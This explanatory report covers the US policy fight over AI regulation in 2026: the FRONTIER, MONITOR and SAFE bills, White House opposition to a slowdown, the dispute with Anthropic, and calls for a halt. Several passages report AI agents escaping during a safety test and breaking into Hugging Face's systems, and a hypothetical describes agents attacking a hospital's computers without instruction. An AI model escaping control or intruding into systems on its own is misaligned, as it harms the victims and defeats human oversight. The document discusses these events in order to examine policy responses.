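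On 16 September three House Republicans, Jay Obernolte of California, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, joined seven Democrats in a letter asking House leaders to act on the summer's "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The signers pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills, but the House leadership had not found time for them. On 17 September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

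Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before it left for a six-week recess. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune was reportedly working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

On 16 September, a broad coalition also wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The signers included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The groups called AI's risks "plausibly existential". They wanted binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and they wanted states to keep the right to pass stronger laws.

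### The bills and drafts of September

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Most of the best-known bills predated Coxon's resignation, and the alarm gave their sponsors a new chance to promote them.

- Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would create a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems.
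- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate.
- Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. They had announced the plan by 4 September, according to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. The bill that Sanders unveiled on 23 September would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported.
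- Senate negotiators had a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Unlike SB 53, it would let a court rule a company's precautions inadequate even if the company had fully followed its own framework.

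The kill switch had the widest appeal, perhaps because it is easy to picture. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported one for models that "go rogue". A kill switch would help against agents on a developer's own computers, but only if staff understood in time what the agents were doing. OpenAI's staff did not understand this before the break-in at Hugging Face. A switch would do little about attack software that agents had left on other people's machines.

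None of these bills got a vote. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, Lau and colleagues report. Fast-tracking a bill avoids the usual need for 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, but any senator can block it by objecting.

### The three main proposals in December

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. On 23 July they introduced its core as a separate bill with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to disclose risks, undergo independent reviews and report dangerous incidents. By December Trahan had revised it and was still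 talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new version.

Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. They released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The table follows their account, and a dash means they give no detail on that point.

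| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | – | Yes |
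| Power to block a release | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes; every advanced model needs approval | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds a model unacceptably dangerous |
| Liability | – | – | Developers answer for unintended actions of their models against third parties |
| Effect on state law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Start date | – | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
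| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |

SAFE is the only one that deals directly with the speed of development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, the step Coxon and Amodei feared most.

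### One model under each bill

Suppose an invented company, Larch, plans to train a model, Larch 5, with ten times the computing power it used for Larch 4. Its engineers will use the model internally for several months, mainly to design experiments for Larch 6, before the company sells it to the public.

Under FRONTIER, Larch would decide how to train the model. It would have to disclose the risks, let an independent organisation review its safety, and tell the government if its agents caused a dangerous incident. A bad review would embarrass Larch but would not automatically stop the launch, because there is no federal standard that the model has to meet. The regulator could still step in if it thought Larch 5 was dangerous.

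Under the July version of the bill, Larch could have responded to such an order by demanding a fast hearing at which the Commerce Secretary had to justify the restriction, and then appealed to the federal courts in Washington, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If Larch had ignored the order, it would have faced fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Ten days of one violation could have cost $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

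Under MONITOR, an independent organisation checks Larch 5, and Larch then needs the regulator's approval before it can sell the model. The government can therefore stop a release by doing nothing, whereas under FRONTIER it has to act. If the regulator took three months to decide, Larch's customers would wait three months even if nobody found a fault.

SAFE would affect Larch earliest. CAISI might limit Larch to three times as much computing power as it used before. Government evaluators working inside the company would test Larch 5 before the engineers could use it, and again before the public could. If CAISI required human supervision, Larch could not leave the design of Larch 6 entirely to agents. If some Larch 5 agents broke into a hospital's computers a month after release, without anyone's instruction, the hospital could seek damages from Larch even if it had never been a customer.

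A rule about model releases would have applied too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. SAFE covers internal use, but a testing requirement alone could not have prevented the attack, because the agents escaped during an OpenAI safety test. Evaluators inside the company might have helped more if they had recognised what the agents' messages meant.

### Objections and replies

The main criticism of the revised FRONTIER Act is that it is too weak. The ARI coalition had asked for government-set safety standards as a bare minimum, and the bill contains none. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defended the July version, partly because it interfered less with state law than the June draft. Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the July version's Republican sponsors, responded to the opposite criticism, that any regulation would hold the US back. She said innovation and guardrails "are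 not opposites" and that the country needed both to stay ahead of its adversaries. Trahan wrote in early December that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver the protections voters wanted. That is a fair argument for a modest bill that can pass, but by then her bill had lost its formal Republican support.

In June, David Sacks predicted that Amodei's similar licensing plan would lead to long queues for approval, and the same objection could be made to MONITOR. Officials could also delay a company's licence to punish it for displeasing the president. Schiff's general answer, written in September, was that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and had failed. That explains why he wants a law, but not why it should require a licence for every advanced model. His better defence may be that MONITOR would change less than it seems to. Hashim and colleagues think it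 would in effect put the Trump administration's existing approach into law, and a published procedure would at least be more predictable than an unexpected export ban.

SAFE's biggest problem is the delay before it takes effect. If it had become law on 3 January 2027, most of its measures would have started in July 2028. Amodei had forecast a far more destructive swarm of agents between March and September 2027. The regulator would need some of the delay to hire evaluators and write standards, and the emergency power to halt a model would provide some protection in the meantime. Beyer said that Congress must act swiftly and "get it right", and that the sponsors were still asking experts and committees for advice on the text.

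Companies may object more to the breadth of SAFE's powers, because an official who can limit how fast AI capabilities grow can shape an entire industry. Jacobs anticipated this objection in the announcement of the outline, saying that the emergency authority was "targeted" at serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Neither remark addresses the power to limit the speed of capability growth, which is ongoing and does not depend on an emergency.

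### Why none had passed

Congress had little time left to pass bills. The Senate returned from its summer break on 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, and the House soon left to campaign until after the election on 3 November. Schiff introduced MONITOR exactly a month before that Congress was due to end. Any bill not passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

The election also changed what each party could gain by waiting. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and the new year, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Thune and Klobuchar's bill still seemed far from a deal then. By December, Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, so they had less reason to accept a weak compromise. They would still need Republican votes to reach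 60 in the Senate.

#### Whether federal law should override state law

The longest-running dispute was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters say a company cannot sensibly build one model that follows fifty sets of rules. Opponents fear Congress will replace strong state laws with weak federal ones, or cancel them without replacing them.

Supporters of preemption repeatedly retreated. In 2025 the Senate almost unanimously rejected a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Republicans tried again that winter through the annual defence bill but gave up, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption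 of state laws* (2026).

Bullock (2026), a lawyer, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed in *Congress Should Do Something*, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law made it "net-negative as written". In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The article reported that the draft would not override the California, New York and Illinois measures, but the law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could override several state laws on AI developers, including those on frontier AI.

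The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but would have let states regulate most uses of AI. The December bills all let stronger state laws stand. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The concession removed safety groups' main objection, but it also gave up what many companies and Republicans had wanted from a federal law. Developers would have to comply with the new federal rules as well as those of California, New York and any other state that acted later. Some Republicans, such as Maloy, can accept this. She praised the SAFE outline for leaving Utah room to set its own safeguards. But she was the only Republican to sponsor any of the three December proposals, while three Republicans had backed FRONTIER in July.

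#### The White House and campaign money

Trump had rejected a slowdown and preferred voluntary commitments. He could veto any bill Congress passed, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each house, which would require many Republicans to oppose him openly.

Political spending by the AI industry also gave candidates in both parties a reason for caution. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light federal regulation and a single national standard, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, as its main target and planned to spend millions of dollars to keep him out of Congress. Lawmakers elsewhere could see that a strict AI bill might draw similar spending against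 them.

Groups that favour regulation also had money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads ARI, helped found the Public First network. AI companies were therefore funding both sides of the campaign, though the commitments to Leading the Future were at least five times Anthropic's gift.

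It is hard to tell how much the spending affected Congress. Groups like these give to candidates who already agree with them, so a donation followed by a friendly vote does not show that the money changed anything. The Senate had also rejected preemption by a wide margin shortly before Leading the Future was founded, and lawmakers wrote stronger bills after the group promised millions. Even without the spending, the calendar and the threat of a veto explain why there is no law. Money probably matters more to the many members who have not taken a position, because they can avoid attack ads by staying silent.

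Companies also tried to shape the bills directly. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Six weeks later Amodei published his principles for a law, including limits on training. If Anthropic supports a bill with those terms in the new Congress, the October draft will look like an early bargaining position, but lobbying for something closer to the draft would give his critics better grounds for doubting him.

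## Why did the Trump administration reject a slowdown?

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought the country with the best AI would dominate the others, credited AI with driving economic growth, and did not believe the warnings. Some of his officials also suspected that companies asking for rules wanted protection from competitors or lawsuits. Yet that summer the administration had banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks and asked OpenAI to restrict one of its own. It seems to have objected more to general rules that would slow the whole industry than to government control of AI.

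### What Trump and his officials said

Trump first dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned. He sounded milder on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, when reporters questioned him at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). But he blamed the alarm on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said that the US led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins".

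The next morning he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He alleged "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it. He wrote that his administration had stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing bad things, and that Amodei was now "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He also claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies in the post, which Chitwood (2026) reproduces in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*. According to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, Trump did not explain what he had stopped Amodei from doing.

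Later that day Trump phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed in front of an audience, and said, "The robots will not be taking over." In another post he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, comparing it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). About a day earlier, he had allowed that guardrails were possible.

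Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive. He told reporters on 14 September that there were "obviously risks to AI" and that he wanted to "regulate smartly", with Congress and the White House agreeing on the rules. But he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", which struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse". He didn't say which companies he meant or what they hoped to gain, according to Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He also said Americans "should not be scared" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had already warned Congress not to smother innovation, backed Trump too.

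### The case against slowing down

#### China

The administration argues on its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies did not, a Chinese company might be the first to automate AI research. That company would face the same unsolved alignment problems, so the slowdown would have changed who took the risk without making anyone safer.

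There was some reason to doubt that China would slow down voluntarily. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for its Foreign Ministry, criticised the calls for a slowdown and complained of "fear-mongering", Scribner reports. His statement seems to conflict with Trump's claim that China was happy about the campaign against AI, although governments sometimes publicly criticise things they privately welcome. Trump also wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but gave no source.

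Altman had already answered this argument in a post quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," and he asked the government to help with international coordination. On this view, a country gains no advantage from building an AI system that its own developer cannot control.

A lead also gives a country some time to slow down. If American companies were six months ahead, a two-month delay would leave them four months ahead. The China argument is strong against a long halt by the US alone, but much weaker against a short delay. It is weaker still against putting independent evaluators inside companies, since they need not delay anything unless they find a problem.

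#### Economic growth

Trump called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration also feared a slowdown could sink the stock market, which AI shares had lifted. Share prices slipped on the morning of 14 September, which ABC News attributed to the prospect of lower demand for advanced chips and for materials to build data centres. Millions of Americans own such shares through their retirement savings, so the concern was not limited to technology investors.

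Altman accepted that slowing down would have a downside but thought it would be "well worth" it. Under Amodei's plan, companies could keep selling their existing models, so the economy would still have AI but would lose some future improvements. One morning's share prices are not enough to judge that loss.

Trump's own example was Google, which he complained wanted to build in Finland because US permits were too difficult to get. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data centre sites, but Stan points out that Trump cited no statement from the company about permits. Building permits are also separate from safety tests, since a government could approve data centres faster and still test the models that run in them.

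#### Doubt about the forecasts

Trump did not explain why he thinks an AI takeover is impossible. He suggested that the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he considers another hoax. The comparison barely supports his argument, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet.

Sceptics outside the government, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, had better objections to forecasts of extinction. Their objections are a reason to doubt Amodei's dates, but they don't show that the people giving the warnings were lying, as the word "hoax" implies, and they don't explain away the break-in at Hugging Face. A president could think extinction very unlikely and still want a reliable way to find out if that judgement was wrong.

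#### Suspicion of the companies

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, wrote on 13 September that Amodei's call looked like "regulatory capture", in which established companies get rules that hold back newer rivals. He said companies were free to slow down and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Garekar reports that he also suspected them of wanting to limit their legal liability, since they would face enormous claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

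Bolt (2026) argued in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, published in the conservative outlet Townhall, that the large companies' proposals would limit open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and alter. This is a serious objection to some kinds of regulation, because a developer that gives its model away may earn too little from it to pay for expensive tests and cannot control what other people do with their copies. But some safety researchers worry about open models because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw cannot recall those copies.

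Trump made almost the opposite complaint. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that bankrupted the leading companies would be unlikely to protect them from competitors.

Lawmakers can meet part of Sacks's objection by exempting smaller developers, as California did. On liability, Amodei's November principles would leave companies open to lawsuits even if they complied with the law. On permission, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for a law, as Sacks had said it could. But the delay was short, which fits Amodei's complaint that a company cannot slow down much alone.

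### An older quarrel with Anthropic

The administration had distrusted talk of AI safety from the start. In February 2025 Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He repeated this suspicion 19 months later when he answered Amodei with his "Trojan horse" remark.

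A year after the Paris speech, the administration clashed with Anthropic over military use of Claude. The Defense Department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said the government had historically reserved that label for US adversaries.

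*Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces Hegseth's full statement. He forbade companies that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement. He accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon shortly afterwards.

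Hegseth's best argument was that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces operate. But a supplier that turns down a contract does not stop the government from buying elsewhere, and the Pentagon soon found another supplier. Hegseth went well beyond replacing Anthropic by trying to cut it off from every military contractor. Anthropic had objected to autonomous weapons partly because it thought AI was not yet reliable enough to control them safely.

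Relations between the White House and Anthropic were still poor in September. Some months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Curi and Caputo (2026) report the remark in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* and also describe a view in the White House that Anthropic employs too many Democrats and "strange Californians".

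This hostility probably made Amodei's proposal easier to dismiss, but it can't be the main reason Trump rejected a slowdown, because Altman and Musk had called for one too. Altman had met Trump the week before, on the sidelines of a Republican convention in Dallas, according to ABC News, but he was no more successful than Amodei.

### The attack on effective altruism

In February, Hegseth complained that Anthropic used the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. In mid-September, a Pentagon account on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian" on Fox News. Sacks said groups linked to the movement were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By 17 September, the administration was running a campaign of internet memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold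 (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning. It dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The movement's supporters compare causes by how much good each dollar does, which led many to favour malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

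Some supporters, known as longtermists, think that protecting future generations should be a top priority. They reason that extinction would prevent the lives of all future people, who could far outnumber those alive today, so even a small reduction in its probability could be worth a great deal. This reasoning drew many of them to work on AI. People who reject it can still worry about AI, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

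The movement is easy for Republicans to attack. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70% of members leaned left, and their average age was 32. Sam Bankman-Fried, a former champion of the movement and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went to prison for fraud.

#### Its links to Anthropic

The White House's allies were right that the movement has connections with Anthropic. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) recounts that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. FTX was one of Anthropic's largest early investors. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, used to lead Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety research. But the movement's money also went to OpenAI, which reportedly received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017.

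A political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House wrote a memo that circulated there in the week of 21 September. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. According to Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, the adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser also listed abortion and veganism among the movement's supposed faults, without tying Amodei to either.

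Amodei has said that he is not a member. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". But people can decline a label and still share many of a movement's ideas, friends and donors. The memo still exaggerated Amodei's role when it placed him at the foundation of a movement that two British academics had started.

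#### Whether the links matter

Two writers outside the administration made related charges. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, Crozier (2026) reported that Anthropic's allies backed supposedly independent organisations that warn about AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) wrote in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement's network before he joined OpenAI, and that the network had helped stage his resignation. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed "heartfelt".

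If Goertzel is right, Coxon's fears predate his time at the companies and did not come from what he saw there, which would make his testimony somewhat less striking. The organisations' agreement is also less impressive because they share funders and friends, so their views are not independent. However, none of this bears on whether AI systems are dangerous. METR based its account of the July attack on transcripts of what the agents did, and Hugging Face, the victim, gave its own account.

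Some critics called the attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern, and Forlini wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. She cited the *Politico* poll, but Public First conducted it when the campaign had hardly started, so it is weak evidence of the campaign's effect. A clearer danger for people who want AI rules is that Republicans who had been open to such rules might come to see safety as a left-wing cause.

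The movement also had critics outside the Republican Party. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous", though this donor had invested in an AI company.

### What the administration had done itself

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and he took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. But from June 2026 his administration played a growing part in deciding who could use the most powerful models.

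| When | Measure | Could a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2026 | Order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release | Yes |
| June | Ban on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, under export control law | No |
| By mid-July | Request that OpenAI limit access to GPT-5.6 | Formally, yes |
| July | Decisions about which organisations could use the newest models, according to CNBC's sources | Unclear |
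| July | Clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities | Unclear |
| 29 September | Executive order and accord on "super intelligence" | Yes, for the accord |

The June order included a 30-day assessment, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). It gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration has since completed the framework for sharing early versions of powerful models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

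In practice, companies may have felt less free than this suggests. The ban on Anthropic's models showed that the White House could find legal grounds to restrict a model when it wanted to. Export control law covers foreigners' access to American technology, so a company that cannot check each user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone.

Citing two unnamed people, CNBC reported that Trump administration officials were choosing who could use new AI models (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices themselves through programmes for trusted partners. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases.

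The uncertainty bothered an industry that had counted on Trump to leave it alone. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in late June that some people in the industry longed for a return to regulation like Biden's. Under an informal system without published rules, companies have to guess what officials will want before a launch.

Trump's line about a strong and smart president describes this system fairly well. The White House watched a few companies and intervened when a model worried officials. That can work quickly, with fewer of the delays that Sacks feared from a licensing agency. But it depends on officials learning of a danger in time, and a review before public release would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

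The summer's measures also mainly addressed people misusing AI. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the June order as covering cybersecurity, voluntary review of frontier models and enforcement against cybercrime. The White House banned Anthropic's models because it feared users could bypass the safeguards. The administration's position is therefore more consistent than it looks, since an official can believe that hackers will misuse a model without believing that the model will act by itself. But the two dangers overlap, because a model that can break into computers for a criminal can also do so without being told to.

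By the end of September Trump had softened his approach somewhat. Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, he signed the voluntary safety accord with six AI companies. The White House unveiled it together with a new executive order (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). At the unveiling, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By early December the administration had announced no binding limit on how fast companies could develop more capable models, though it had gained substantial informal control over their release.

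### Conservatives who disagreed

Several prominent people on the right had broken with the administration over AI, for different reasons. Musk, a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, called the government's treatment of Anthropic in February "attempted corporate murder". His complaint was that the government had interfered too much with a company's freedom to refuse a contract.

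Populist conservatives wanted the administration to intervene more. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck had signed a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Humans First and the Institute for Family Studies had also pressed for stricter controls. The populists share Vance's distrust of large technology companies, but he suspects the companies of wanting regulation for their own benefit, while the populists want it because they do not trust the companies to operate without it.

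Republicans in state government also acted independently. Florida has a Republican governor and legislature, and many of Trump's closest advisers had built their careers there. In September, the state tried to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, a stricter demand than the voluntary steps Altman had just accepted.

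## Who wanted a halt, and could other countries be brought in?

Campaigners who thought pacing was too weak wanted companies to stop building more powerful AI until somebody could show that it was safe. No government had agreed to that by early December 2026. Chinese officials also worried about losing control of AI, but they rejected calls to slow down. China was close enough behind the United States that the US could probably gain only months by slowing down alone. Of the other governments that acted or made proposals that autumn, only the European Union had rules it could enforce.

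### What the campaigners demanded

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon as an early signer. Within weeks more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

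The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The signers did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or who would enforce the ban. That vagueness probably made it easier for Bannon to sign the same text as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Stuart Russell, another signer, called the text a proposal "to require adequate safety measures" rather than a ban in the usual sense, as Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

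At the same time, the institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. He apparently got that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported unregulated development, but many of the other 95% may have wanted only moderate rules.

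The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president is Nate Soares, has a much more detailed plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the US and China to lead. Its main terms are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size at which California's safety law begins to apply.
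- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may do research aimed at more capable general AI, though narrow uses such as self-driving cars are exempt.
- People may go on using existing models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as many operations as the limit allows to train R1, a model it released in early 2025. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of success and broadly agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the more advanced systems. They think meeting these conditions could take decades. No government has adopted the draft, and they admit that the political will for it does not exist.

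PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to pause development of advanced general-purpose AI and eventually secure a binding treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group describes the pause as a way to gain time. Its underlying demand is that nobody build superintelligence until people know how to keep it safe and under control. The group also warned that its money would run out in October 2026.

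Street protests were small. About two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco on 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). On 20 October activists walked out in 50 US cities and on college campuses, but only about two dozen gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco office (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026). Both events took place on working days, but even so, many more people told *Politico*'s pollsters that they favoured a pause than were ready to demonstrate for one.

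Irreplaceable, the nonprofit that organised the October walkout, wanted a freeze so that the public and Congress could set rules. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched the group in August, and some protesters carried signs about the water that data centres use. Congress could meet Irreplaceable's condition by passing a good law, even if nobody had solved alignment, whereas MIRI wanted a much longer halt.

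The Center for AI Safety led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The statement ends with a call to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". It does not ask Anthropic to stop training, and it sets no condition that Anthropic could meet.

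The center published the statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They included Soares, three leaders of PauseAI, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. But *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) points out that people who want AI built as fast as possible also signed, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for that purpose. The signatures are therefore evidence of distrust in Anthropic but only weak evidence of support for a halt.

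### Why campaigners thought pacing too weak

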